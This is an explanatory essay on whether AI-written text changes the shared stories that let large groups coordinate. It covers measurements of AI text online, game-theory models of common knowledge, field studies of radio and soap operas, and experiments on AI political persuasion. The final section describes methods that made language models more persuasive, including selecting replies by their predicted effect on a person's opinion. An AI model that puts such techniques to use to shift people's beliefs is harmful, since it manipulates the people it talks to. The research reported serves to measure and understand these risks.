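# AI-Written Shared Narratives and Their Effect on How Large Groups Coordinate

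## What is a shared narrative, and what is new when AI writes it?

A shared narrative is a story about a group's identity, history or rules that many members accept and expect others to accept. Nations, religions, markets and companies depend on such stories to some degree. Until recently, people wrote all of them. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI systems have written a growing share of the text in which groups describe themselves, and scholars disagree about how much difference this makes.

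Money is the easiest example to start with. A baker who sells bread for a banknote gets a piece of paper that nobody can eat. Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens* and *Nexus*, told Bruce Edwards of the International Monetary Fund's magazine *F&D* in 2024 that money is "basically the only story that everybody believes". "Believes" is slightly the wrong word, because a baker who privately thinks the currency is a swindle will still take the note as long as the miller will take it tomorrow. A baker who trusts the currency but thinks the neighbours have stopped trusting it will refuse the note. The definition therefore requires both that people accept the story and that they expect others to accept it.

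Such stories include myths, ideologies and institutional stories. Myths tell of origins or a sacred past, and usually no living author can correct them. Believers have made billions of portraits of Jesus, as Harari pointed out to Nathan Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, although no record describes what Jesus looked like. Ideologies, such as Soviet communism, make claims about how a society works and how people ought to run it, and their supporters argue for them openly. Institutional stories are those a named body publishes about itself on a particular date, such as a press release, a mission statement or an official history, and the body can revise them a week later. These categories overlap (a school textbook's account of a nation's founding can belong to all three), but the distinctions matter because researchers have counted AI-written text in press releases,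 newspapers and web pages, and those counts are only indirect evidence about myths and ideologies.

### A new author, or a new kind of printing press?

Harari observes that chimpanzees cooperate only in very small groups, while billions of humans belong to the same trade networks. He argues that strangers need a reason to trust one another, and that believing the same stories gives them one. His example in the Gardels interview is the atom bomb. A brilliant physicist cannot build one alone, because the project also needs millions of miners, engineers and farmers. A shared mythology or ideology gets them to work together, and its factual accuracy matters much less than that of the physics.

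A printing press copies what its owner decides to print, but Harari holds that AI is an agent, not a tool, because it can make decisions and produce ideas by itself. So for the first time, he told Edwards, "the stories that sustain human societies are generated by a nonhuman intelligence". Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, a summary of his January 2026 talk in Davos, records his later, stronger claim that AI will take over everything made of words, including laws, books and religions.

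The weak point in the argument is the step from writing stories to sustaining societies. Most stories never gain a wide following. In Harari's own account of Christianity, perhaps a few thousand people met Jesus or heard rumours about him, and the story had its enormous effect only after centuries of preaching, painting and cathedral-building, so ease of drafting does not explain that effect.

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans (2025) take a rival view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They think it is a mistake to treat these systems mainly as intelligent agents. They group them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price reduces a vast number of facts about production to one number,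 which is useful even though it loses most of the detail. On their account, a large model condenses the written record in a similar way, but users can then rearrange the result, turning plain prose into ornate prose or one argument into another. Somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

An investigator who accepts Harari's view would watch what the systems themselves decide to write, while one who accepts Farrell and colleagues' view would watch the systems' owners, the writers whose text went into training, and the institutions, like libel law and peer review, that grew up to restrain earlier technologies. In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues judged that AI systems remained very far from the abilities of intelligent agents. That judgement has held up poorly, but their comparison with print doesn't depend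 on it. The printing press was not an agent, and they still give it an important role in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. A machine that only recombined old stories could still change which ones circulate, so how AI-written narratives affect large groups remains an open question on either view.

### How a language model writes

The AI systems discussed here are language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A model with only this training continues a text in whatever way its training data make likely, so developers add a later stage, called post-training, to shape how it answers. In one common method, people rate the model's outputs, and further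 training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Farrell and colleagues put the number of such raters in the tens of thousands.

Whoever runs the finished product can also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A short system prompt can greatly change which claims the model accepts. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, gave a small open model a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston and the number of its ten "peers" that had accepted it, then asked for a one-word verdict. When the system prompt described a credulous character, one peer's endorsement was enough for the model to accept even implausible temperatures. The same model rejected every forecast, however many peers endorsed it, when the prompt described a hardened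 sceptic.

### How much public text AI already writes

The estimate that AI writes about a third of new web text comes from Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They took monthly samples of web pages from the Internet Archive, from August 2022 to May 2025, and ran the longest paragraph in the oldest saved copy of each page through Pangram, a commercial AI-writing detector. By mid-2025 the detector classed roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from about zero before ChatGPT. The popular version of the figure omits that the sample included only English pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words, and that "assisted" covers text a person wrote with AI help. The figure is also a share of new sites and doesn't measure how many people read them.

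Press releases are closer to the subject, because an organisation uses them to tell its own story. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 537,413 corporate releases and 15,919 from United Nations country teams. On Newswire, one of three corporate distribution services in the study, AI had written or substantially modified about 24% of the text by September 2024. On PRNewswire, which larger companies tend to use, the share was about 16%. At the UN, it rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024.

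Liang and colleagues estimate the share of AI text in a whole body of writing, rather than judging single documents, by comparing it with known human and known AI samples. They call the results a lower bound, because the method misses AI text that people have edited heavily and text from models that imitate people well. But when they tested the method on mixtures of known composition, it slightly overestimated the AI share every time. For example, it estimated 13.1% for a set of UN releases with 10% AI text. If a similar error applies to the UN's 13.7%, the true share would be nearer 11%.

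The main source for newspapers is *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025). The team used the AI detector Pangram to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 American papers published between June and September 2025. It labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and another 3.9% as mixed. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Weather reports, which have little bearing on national identity, had the highest rate of any topic. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles. The bylines on flagged pieces included senators, governors and chief executives, who argue in public about what a country is and what it should do. Of 200 flagged articles that the team checked by hand, 7 disclosed the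 use of AI.

Some of the researchers behind the newspaper study work for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector. The team also ran a rival detector, GPTZero, on a sample of 1,000 articles. Its labels matched 98% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78% of its "AI" labels, a gap that Russell and colleagues attribute mostly to articles of mixed authorship.

#### Why the estimates disagree

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most careful estimate for the whole web, including old pages, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimated that about 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Among English-only pages, the share was 32.8%. Growth has sped up from 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024 to 8.1 since January 2025, so the levelling-off that Liang and colleagues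 saw in press releases up to 2024 may not have lasted.

Visokay and colleagues got there by correcting the detectors' mistakes. The basic arithmetic is simple. Let *s* be the share of AI pages that a detector catches, and *w* the share of human pages that it wrongly flags. If the true share of AI pages is *p*, the detector will flag a share

*f* = *p* · *s* + (1 − *p*) · *w*, which gives *p* = (*f* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*).

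To find *w*, they ran the main detector, an open version of Pangram, on pages saved before 2022, when almost any flag had to be a false alarm. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. It caught about 72% of the text on one benchmark of fully AI-written English. At those English rates, a raw count of 20% would mean a true share of about 23%. A raw count would be nearly worthless for the bilingual pages, because the detector flags more than a quarter of those written by humans. The full model makes this correction separately by language, page length, type of domain and position in the web's network of links, and includes the uncertainty in the final estimate.

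Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used the same archive and the same open detector but found far less AI writing. In a random sample of 10,000 English pages from July 2026, about 10% showed signs of AI authorship. The share was more than a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release, and The Next Web (2026) warned readers against confusing the two figures. The higher figure is based on fewer pages, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date that Pew could read.

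For English pages in the summer of 2026, Pew's estimate is 10% and that of Visokay and colleagues is 33%. Missed pages can't account for the whole difference. If a detector caught 72% of AI text and never flagged human text, correcting for the pages it missed would raise Pew's 10% only to 14%. More likely, the two teams counted different things. Pew looked for pages that AI had probably written or substantially edited, while Visokay and colleagues counted pages with any AI-edited text.

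Newer work supports that reading. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that the best current detectors catch 97% of fully AI-written texts and almost never mislabel English text written by humans. Detectors still have trouble with edited text, and much of that trouble comes from differing definitions of AI text. Some test collections label a document as AI-written after a model has changed 2% of its words, whereas Pangram does so only past a certain amount of editing.

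Desai and colleagues also separate a text's prose from its ideas, meaning what the author decided to say. This distinction may matter more for shared narratives than any of the percentages. If a press officer decides the message and a model phrases it, the counts above treat the text as AI-written even though the story is human. A prose detector would also miss a story that came from AI if a minister took a model's account of the nation's past and retold it in their own words.

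### From a written story to joint action

AI text also tends to appear on less prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains by how many important sites link to them. In the most central group, which includes the European Union, Harvard and the *Financial Times*, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the least central group, which includes a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder. On .gov domains, the figure was 5.8%. Links are only a rough guide to readership, but the quarter of web pages that contain AI text probably make up much less than a quarter of what people read on the web. However, people also read AI text in private chatbot conversations, which none of these counts include. Around half of American adults now use chatbots, 24% of them daily, according to Pew Research Center.

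We therefore need to break the question of whether AI could change which beliefs take hold in large groups into steps. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can serve as an example of the general case.

1. **Writing the story.** Someone, or some system, composes a believable account of the bank's troubles.
2. **Reaching people.** Depositors come across it, in the news, in a feed or in a chatbot's answer.
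3. **Changing beliefs.** Some of those who read it come to think the bank is unsafe, which is the effect that persuasion experiments measure.
4. **Making the belief common knowledge.** Depositors learn that other depositors believe it, that the others know this of them, and so on.
5. **Changing joint action.** They queue for their money, and the bank fails.

Evidence about one step does not show that the next one follows. The figures on AI's share of public text cover the first step and a little of the second. Not every case needs all five steps. A depositor who thinks the rumour is false will still join the queue if everyone else seems likely to. And a chatbot could persuade a million depositors of the rumour privately, one at a time, without starting a run, if each thought the others still trusted the bank.

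## How do shared stories help large groups act together?

In a coordination problem, each person's best action depends on what they expect the others to do. A depositor deciding whether to join a bank run faces this kind of problem, as does a worker deciding whether to strike or a shopkeeper deciding whether to accept an unfamiliar banknote. A shared story can help people solve such a problem by changing what they expect of one another, even without changing what any of them wants.

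### Two farmers and a ditch

Suppose two farmers, Ana and Ben, could dig a drainage ditch between their fields. If both turn up, each gets 4. A farmer who turns up alone gets 0. A farmer who stays at home and weeds gets 3, whatever the other does.

Let *p* be Ana's estimate of the chance that Ben will turn up. Digging is worth 4 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p* to her on average, and staying at home is worth 3. She digs only if 4*p* is at least 3, so *p* must be at least 75%.

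If Ana puts the chance at 60%, digging is worth 2.4 and she stays at home, even though she wants the ditch. Suppose she then hears the old people tell how the families on this river have always dug together in spring, and her estimate rises to 80%. Digging is now worth 3.2, so she digs. The story has changed her estimate, but not how much she enjoys digging or values the ditch.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes. If both farmers dig, neither gains by going home (3 instead of 4), and if both stay at home, neither gains by turning up alone (0 instead of 3). Both would prefer the ditch, but they could easily go for years without one. Which outcome they reach depends on their expectations of each other, since their tastes and the payoffs are the same either way.

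If the payoffs change slightly, a story that only leads Ana to expect Ben to dig no longer helps. Suppose a farmer who stays at home while the other digs gets 5, because the neighbour's ditch drains both fields. Ana now does better at home whatever Ben does (5 against 4 if he digs, 3 against 0 if he doesn't), so she won't dig even if she is certain that he will. This is a free-rider problem. A story might still help, but it would have to change the payoffs, for example by making her ashamed to stay at home or afraid of what the neighbours will do to her.

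### Knowing that the others know

Ana needs a reason for her 80% estimate. Ben faces the same choice, so what she expects him to do depends on what she thinks he expects of her. If her grandmother told her the story in private, she has no reason to expect anything new of Ben. Even if she knows that Ben has heard it too, he will dig only if he expects her to dig, so she has to consider whether he knows that she has heard it.

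Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis used the idea in 1969 to explain how conventions work, and the game theorist Robert Aumann gave it a mathematical form in 1976. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for redesigning social networks, gives the example of people from around the world who may all speak English but are stuck in their separate languages until they find out that the others speak it too. The same thing happens with opinions. Most members of a group can privately reject a custom but keep following it because each thinks that the rest approve, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

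Taken literally, common knowledge requires an infinite series of beliefs about other people's beliefs, which nobody has ever held. Weyl and colleagues call this condition "absurdly stringent" and rely on a weaker version from game theory, in which people only have to be confident enough. In the ditch example, the threshold is 75%. Suppose somebody tells the story at a village meeting, and each farmer who hears it is at least 75% sure that the other was listening. The plan "dig if you heard the story" then works for both of them. If each farmer instead got the same story, word for word, in a private letter and thought there was a 60% chance that the other had got one, the plan would fail.

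People can sometimes coordinate without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had no way to arrange a place or time. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. The station's only advantage over many other places is that people expect others to think of it. Schelling called such an option a focal point. Stories can create focal points, for example by making one river the obvious border or one anniversary the obvious day for a march.

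In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that public ceremonies help people coordinate because everyone present can see that everyone else is watching. He applied the same reasoning to advertising. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) recounts his finding that advertisers pay more per viewer when the audience is large, and that companies selling products with a strong social side are the most likely to buy these expensive slots. The higher price would be hard to explain if advertisers only wanted to inform each viewer separately, but it makes sense if customers also want to know what other customers have seen.

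The audience that matters is the group that has to coordinate, which may be quite small. *Local Media and the Shaping of Social Norms* (Gonzalez-Torres, 2022), a study of the Ebola outbreak, starts from the idea that local media may have a special influence on norms because the information they carry becomes common knowledge within a community. A villager who hears a national broadcast knows that millions of strangers may have heard it, but may be much less sure that their neighbors did.

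### How much weight does a public statement get?

Morris and Shin's paper is mainly known for a model that quantifies this. In the model, each person in a large population picks a number, trying to be close both to some true value and to what the others pick. An investor valuing a share is in roughly this position, since both the company's real prospects and what other investors will pay matter.

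Each person has two pieces of evidence. The public signal *y* is information that everyone receives and knows the others have received. The private signal *x* differs from person to person, and each person sees only their own. Both signals equal the truth plus a random error. A signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so a more accurate signal has a higher precision. The public signal has precision *a*, and the private signal has precision *b*. The strength of the coordination motive, *r*, lies between 0 (the person cares only about the truth) and 1 (the person cares only about matching the others).

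The best choice for each person is then

choice = (1 − *r*) × (their estimate of the truth) + *r* × (their estimate of the average choice).

Their estimate of the truth weights each signal by its precision, which gives (*ay* + *bx*) / (*a* + *b*). To estimate the average choice, suppose that everybody puts a weight *k* on their private signal and 1 − *k* on the public one. In a large population the private errors cancel out, so the average choice is *k* times the truth plus (1 − *k*) times *y*. Putting this back into the first equation and collecting the terms in *x* gives

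*k* = *b*(*rk* + 1 − *r*) / (*a* + *b*), and therefore *k* = *b*(1 − *r*) / (*a* + *b*(1 − *r*)).

The rest of the weight falls on the public signal:

weight on the public signal = *a* / (*a* + *b*(1 − *r*)).

Without a coordination motive, people weight each signal by its accuracy. As *r* rises, they behave as if their private evidence had become less accurate.

| Coordination motive *r* | Weight on public signal, both equally precise (*a* = *b* = 1) | Weight on public signal, private four times as precise (*a* = 1, *b* = 4) |
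| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 10/11 | 5/7 |

In the bottom right-hand entry, each person's private evidence is four times as precise as the public statement. The statement's precision would justify a weight of only 20%, but it gets 71%.

People in this population can give the public signal extra weight without being gullible. When the public and private signals are equally precise, my best guess at the truth gives each half the weight. But my best guess at the average person's guess gives three quarters of the weight to the public signal, because I know what public signal others saw and can only infer their private ones from my own. My guess at what others think others guess gives it seven eighths. The more I care about matching other people, the more these higher-level guesses matter, and each level is closer to the public signal.

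The drawback is that an error in the public signal pushes everyone in the same direction, while private errors cancel out over a large population. Morris and Shin add that people who give their own evidence little weight also have little reason to collect any. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, found the same heightened sensitivity to public information in a broader class of economic models. Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr (2023) apply the idea to social norms, where people rely on public information because it helps them conform.

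It is easy to read too much into the result. Morris and Shin show that a more accurate public signal can make people worse off, but only when *r* is above 0.5 and

*b* / *a* > 1 / ((2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)).

The right-hand side is smallest at *r* = 0.75, where it equals 8, so improving the public signal does harm only if each person's private evidence is already more than eight times as precise as that signal. *Social Value of Public Information* (Svensson, 2005), a reply to the paper, calls the model "Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con" in its subtitle. Morris and Shin also treat the wish to match others as a zero-sum contest, so society gains nothing when people agree. But Ana and Ben's aim is to agree, so relying heavily on a public story may be what they need.

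These objections don't undermine the weighting formula, which is the part that matters for shared narratives. A statement can have more influence than its accuracy warrants because people know that others have seen it. The formula has no term for the author, so a machine-written statement would carry the same weight as a human-written one if people thought it equally accurate and knew it was equally public. But the formula describes people estimating a fact, and it is less clear what "accuracy" means for a story about who a nation's true heirs are.

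### Storytellers in the Philippines

Researchers have rarely tested the very old idea that stories coordinate people, although Harari's argument about strangers trusting one another depends on it. Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, tried to test it among the Agta, who live mostly by fishing, hunting and gathering in north-eastern Luzon, in the Philippines. Three elders told the team four stories. In one, a male sun and a female moon fight over who will light the sky, prove equally strong, and agree to take the day and the night in turn. The team also sorted 89 stories from seven foraging societies by subject and found that about 70% dealt with social behaviour.

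They then asked 297 people in 18 camps to name the best storytellers in their camp, and had 290 adults play a game with rice. Each player saw photographs of up to ten camp-mates and received one token per photograph. Each token was worth 125 grams of rice, about a meal for one person. Players privately chose whether to keep each token or give it to someone in the photographs. On average, they kept 62.6% of their tokens.

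Players gave away more of their rice in camps with more highly rated storytellers, about 2.2 percentage points more for each extra percentage point in the camp's average share of storyteller nominations (95% confidence interval about 0.5 to 3.8). The odds that camp-mates named someone as a person they wanted to live with were nearly twice as high for good storytellers, a larger advantage than a reputation for fishing brought. Good storytellers also had on average 0.53 more living children than other people.

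Smith and colleagues describe their findings as "largely correlational", and with only 18 camps, other explanations are quite possible. Friendly camps may tell more stories. Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016) had already reported in *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* that Agta camps with fewer changes in membership showed more reciprocal sharing, as one would expect if people are generous to neighbours they will meet again. In the later study, the team allowed for how often people interacted in 11 of the camps, and the link with storytelling held up.

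The game also doesn't match the theory. The paper separates coordination problems from free-rider problems and proposes that stories solve the first kind. But a player who keeps the rice has more rice, whatever anybody else does. The game therefore measures generosity in a situation closer to the altered ditch example, where expectations alone didn't help. The result may well be real, but it is poor evidence that stories work because people learn from them what others will do.

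### The same soap opera, in public and in private

An experiment could isolate the effect of common knowledge by giving two groups the same story and changing only whether they know that others are hearing it. A 2013 field experiment came close to this in San Bartolomé Quialana, a village of about 2,500 people in the Mexican state of Oaxaca. The village has a loudspeaker on top of its town hall. The experiment used a 57-minute audio soap opera, produced with UNESCO's help, in which a loving husband slowly turns violent. The script included lines such as "citizens of Quialana believe that beating women is wrong", so listeners heard about their neighbours' opinions as well as an argument.

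The village is hilly, so the loudspeaker reached only some houses. Some households within its reach were invited to listen together in a cafeteria next to the town hall, while the rest could hear the broadcast from home. Outside its reach, fieldworkers gave some households the programme on a CD to play by themselves and hinted that it was an exclusive preview. The remaining households got nothing. Over the next few days, 340 people in 200 households answered a survey.

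Listening in private had no detectable effect. People whose households were invited to the cafeteria scored 0.65 standard deviations higher than the CD group on believing that the community saw violence against women as a serious problem. They were 20 percentage points more likely to say they would intervene if a neighbour beat his wife, and 20 points more likely to sign a petition for a support group. The public version did better even though only about a quarter of the invited households went to the cafeteria, while every CD household took part. People who could only hear the loudspeaker from home also changed their views of what the community thought, but the evidence that they changed their own attitudes and actions was weaker.

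The invited group also became more pessimistic about whether the next generation of men would be less violent. Perhaps the broadcast made public both that the village disapproved of the violence and that the violence was common.

This is the most direct evidence available that telling a story publicly can have an effect separate from its content. However, the study covered only one village, one broadcast and a few days. Invitations and CDs were assigned at random within each area, but the hills determined which area a household was in, so an unmeasured difference between the two parts of the village could account for some of the gap. Most of the outcomes are survey answers, and people in the public groups may just have learned what they were supposed to say. That is less of a problem in a study of norms, because learning what one is supposed to say is a good part of learning a norm.

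### A radio drama in Rwanda

*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) reports a longer and larger experiment. Ten years after the Rwandan genocide, the non-governmental organisation LaBenevolencija began broadcasting *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), a soap opera about two communities that turn to violence over land and favouritism. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace.

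Paluck matched 12 communities into six similar pairs and randomly chose one community in each pair to hear *Musekeweya*. The other heard a soap opera about health and AIDS. In each community, 40 adults (480 in all) gathered once a month for a year to listen to that month's four episodes.

At the end of the year, the *Musekeweya* listeners believed much the same things as the others about the causes of violence and the duties of bystanders. Where their beliefs differed, they went against the programme's message. For instance, listeners were slightly less likely to think that traumatised people can recover. But their sense of how people ought to behave had changed. Somebody with a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within their own group would have had about a 40% chance after a year of listening. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree.

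They then acted on it at a farewell party, where the researchers gave each community a portable stereo and a set of tapes and wrote down how people decided to share them. In the health groups, somebody usually proposed handing the stereo to the local official and everybody agreed. The transcripts contain one dissenting opinion and one remark about the group's ability to cooperate across all six health groups, compared with seven of each across the six *Musekeweya* groups. These numbers are tiny, but the evidence is more convincing than another questionnaire because people thought they were off the record and the stereo was valuable.

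The famous summary, that the programme changed norms and not beliefs, calls for some caution. Several of the "norm" questions, such as whether "I advise my children" to marry within the group, are as much about the speaker's own position as anyone else's. The question most plainly about other people, whether there was mistrust in the community, showed no significant change. Everybody in Paluck's study also listened in a group, so the experiment compares two stories but, unlike the Mexican experiment, can't separate public from private listening. Paluck does suspect that the groups were important, because people who listen together become aware of what the others have heard and how they reacted.

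### Hate radio, and whether anyone was listening

Rwanda is also the standard example of how much harm public stories can do. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station founded by Hutu extremists, began broadcasting in July 1993. During the genocide of April to July 1994, it called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority and sometimes told listeners where to find particular victims.

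Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the violence the station caused. The method resembles the Mexican one because Rwanda's many hills block radio signals more or less at random. Yanagizawa-Drott compared the share of each village that had reception with the number of people local courts later prosecuted for violence there. In total, about 77,000 people were prosecuted for organised militia violence and 432,000 for individual attacks. A rise of one standard deviation in coverage went with 12–13% more participants. Nationally, the station would account for about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly a tenth of the total. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the less extreme state station, had no such effect, which suggests that the effect came from the content rather than from radio reception itself.

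Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 6,000 additional militia members to the direct effect of the broadcasts and about 16,000 to spillovers from neighbouring villages with reception. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the broadcasts won over a small number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face. An earlier version of the paper, from 2012, included a model in which mass media could increase participation by helping people coordinate, apart from any effect of the content.

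Critics doubt that the estimate measures what it appears to. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, points out that it is based on where people could have heard the station, not on who heard it. In the median village, only 10% of the area had reception. Similar studies in other countries have checked reception against surveys or radio subscriptions, but Yanagizawa-Drott's did not. Danning also found that adding reception to the statistical model didn't improve its predictions of violence in villages that weren't used to fit it.

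I don't think the prediction test settles much.

Even if radio caused a tenth of the violence, it could easily add little to a forecast of which villages would be the most violent, especially when so few had good reception. A better objection is that people with reception did not necessarily listen, although a purely random mismatch between the two would normally make the estimated effect too small, not too large.

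In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus questions the received view of the Rwandan genocide as the textbook case of radio sparking mass killing. He draws on the timing and reach of the broadcasts and on interviews with perpetrators to argue that the messages mattered only within a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) observed that this is compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's result, which compares villages within a country where the killing was already under way. The 10% of participants attributed to the station is still an enormous number of people, but the station didn't recruit the other 90%.

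In Germany, the effect of radio depended on who controlled it and who was listening. According to Adena and colleagues (2015), radio slowed the growth of the Nazi vote while Weimar governments controlled political news, and helped the Nazis once Hitler's government had taken control. Danning, summarising their findings, reports that the anti-Semitic broadcasts that followed led to more denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, but fewer in places where anti-Semitism had historically been low. The Morris and Shin model does not allow for this difference, because everyone in it agrees about what a public signal means.

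### Do interests and institutions do the real work?

A sceptic can accept most of this evidence and still think that the story comes after the decision to cooperate. On this view, people cooperate because it benefits them, because somebody will punish them if they don't, or because an institution guarantees the outcome. They then use the story to justify what they were going to do anyway.

The ditch example shows how strong this position is. Suppose the village imposes a fine of 1 on anyone who stays at home. Staying at home is now worth 2 instead of 3, so Ana digs if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that Ben will. Her original estimate of 60% is enough, without anyone telling her about the families on the river. With a fine of more than 3, she would dig even if she were certain of being alone. Enforcement also works on free riders, who would stay at home even if a story convinced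 them that others intended to dig.

Bank runs also suggest that whether people act on a shared story depends partly on their interests. In *Crisis without Collapse*, which tries to explain why capitalism keeps surviving its predicted end, Ova (2026) counts the days between the start of a wave of bank failures and a government backstop for deposits across the system. It took 816 days in the early 1930s, 18 days in 2008 and 2 days in 2023. Depositors lost about $1.3 billion in the 1930s crisis and nothing in 2023. Frightening stories about banks spread much faster in 2023, but a depositor with a guarantee has little reason to care whether a story is true or whether the neighbours believe it. Ova also explains the rarity of revolutions partly by interests, arguing that governing elites redistribute just enough income to keep revolt unattractive.

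Even RTLM fits the sceptic's account. The station told listeners, correctly, that the government would not punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property. Many perpetrators wanted the property, so a calculating person with no particular hatred could have found this information useful.

The best reply is that institutions themselves depend on shared expectations. La Ferrara (2017) defines them as rules and structures that constrain behaviour, aggregate preferences and "coordinate beliefs". The village fine works only if somebody collects it, and the collector will bother only if the other villagers are likely to help enforce it. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd has to guess whether the rest of the unit will obey. In March 2023, the American authorities announced their backstop on a Sunday evening, before the Asian markets opened, because it had to be public before depositors could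 act on their fears. The backstop calmed people because they expected it to work, and they expected that because a government with a great deal of money stood behind it.

Interests also don't always determine what people do. Ana and Ben have the same interests when they dig as when they stay at home, so payoffs alone can't be used to predict which they will do. The experiments help here because they hold institutions roughly constant. Families in Quialana had the same laws and mayor whether they heard the soap opera from a loudspeaker or a CD. Paluck's paired communities had the same government, and the programme offered no reward for arguing about a stereo.

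This reply supports a smaller claim than Harari's. A story can affect which outcome a group reaches when people's interests allow several, and it can help hold an institution together, but it is unlikely to get people to cooperate when each does better by staying out, whatever the others do. The experiments that support even this smaller claim involved a few hundred people each and measured petitions, survey answers and the sharing of a stereo. Causes are much harder to separate at the scale of nations. RTLM told people that the killing would go unpunished while the authorities were in fact encouraging it. The story and the enforcement therefore both encouraged people to take part, and comparing villages with and without a signal cannot show what either would have done alone.

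## Can AI systems change what individual people believe?

In experiments, a typed conversation of about ten minutes with a language model often moves people's stated opinion on a political question by around 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100, which is more than skilled human persuaders achieve in the same chat format. Most of that change fades within months. In the bank run example, these experiments cover the third step, changing beliefs, mainly for opinions about policies, candidates and disputed facts.

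### How a persuasion experiment works

In a typical experiment, participants, usually people who take online surveys for money, rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns each person either to a conversation with a model instructed to argue for the statement or to a control group that has no such conversation. Everyone then rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average second ratings, usually adjusted for their first ratings.

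Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, the persuaded group ends at 62 and the control group ends at 52. The effect is 10 points, because the control group shows that 2 of the 12 points would have appeared anyway. The same average effect could result from everyone moving by 10 points, which would produce few converts, or from one person in five moving by 50 while the rest stayed where they were, which would produce many.

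### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports what was probably the largest set of such experiments at the time. Its three studies had 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants, all in the UK. The reported total of 76,977 may count some people more than once. In each conversation, one of 19 models argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two rounds of messages and still get paid, but on average they stayed for seven rounds, which took about nine minutes.

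Talking to a model changed opinions more than reading a message it had written. GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points, or 41%, further in conversation than with a 200-word message. For GPT-4.5, the gap was 3.6 points. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in two American studies. The British experiments were larger and could detect smaller differences, but a gap of 3 or 4 points isn't especially small, so sample size may not fully explain why the results differ.

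The team then looked at what made some models more persuasive than others. Size helped a little: the team estimates that a tenfold increase in training computation adds about 1.6 points. Post-training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were probably the same size, yet the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, slightly more than the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI discloses little about its methods, so the team can't tell which change was responsible.

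Hackenburg and colleagues also tried their own post-training method. They used 56,283 conversations to train a copy of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change the other person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The method added only about 0.6 points for the big commercial models, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

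Instructions also made a difference. The researchers gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies, and the most effective was to supply lots of facts and evidence. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than no strategy. These were deep canvassing, which involves drawing out a person's views before arguing, and moral reframing, which involves appealing to the listener's own values.

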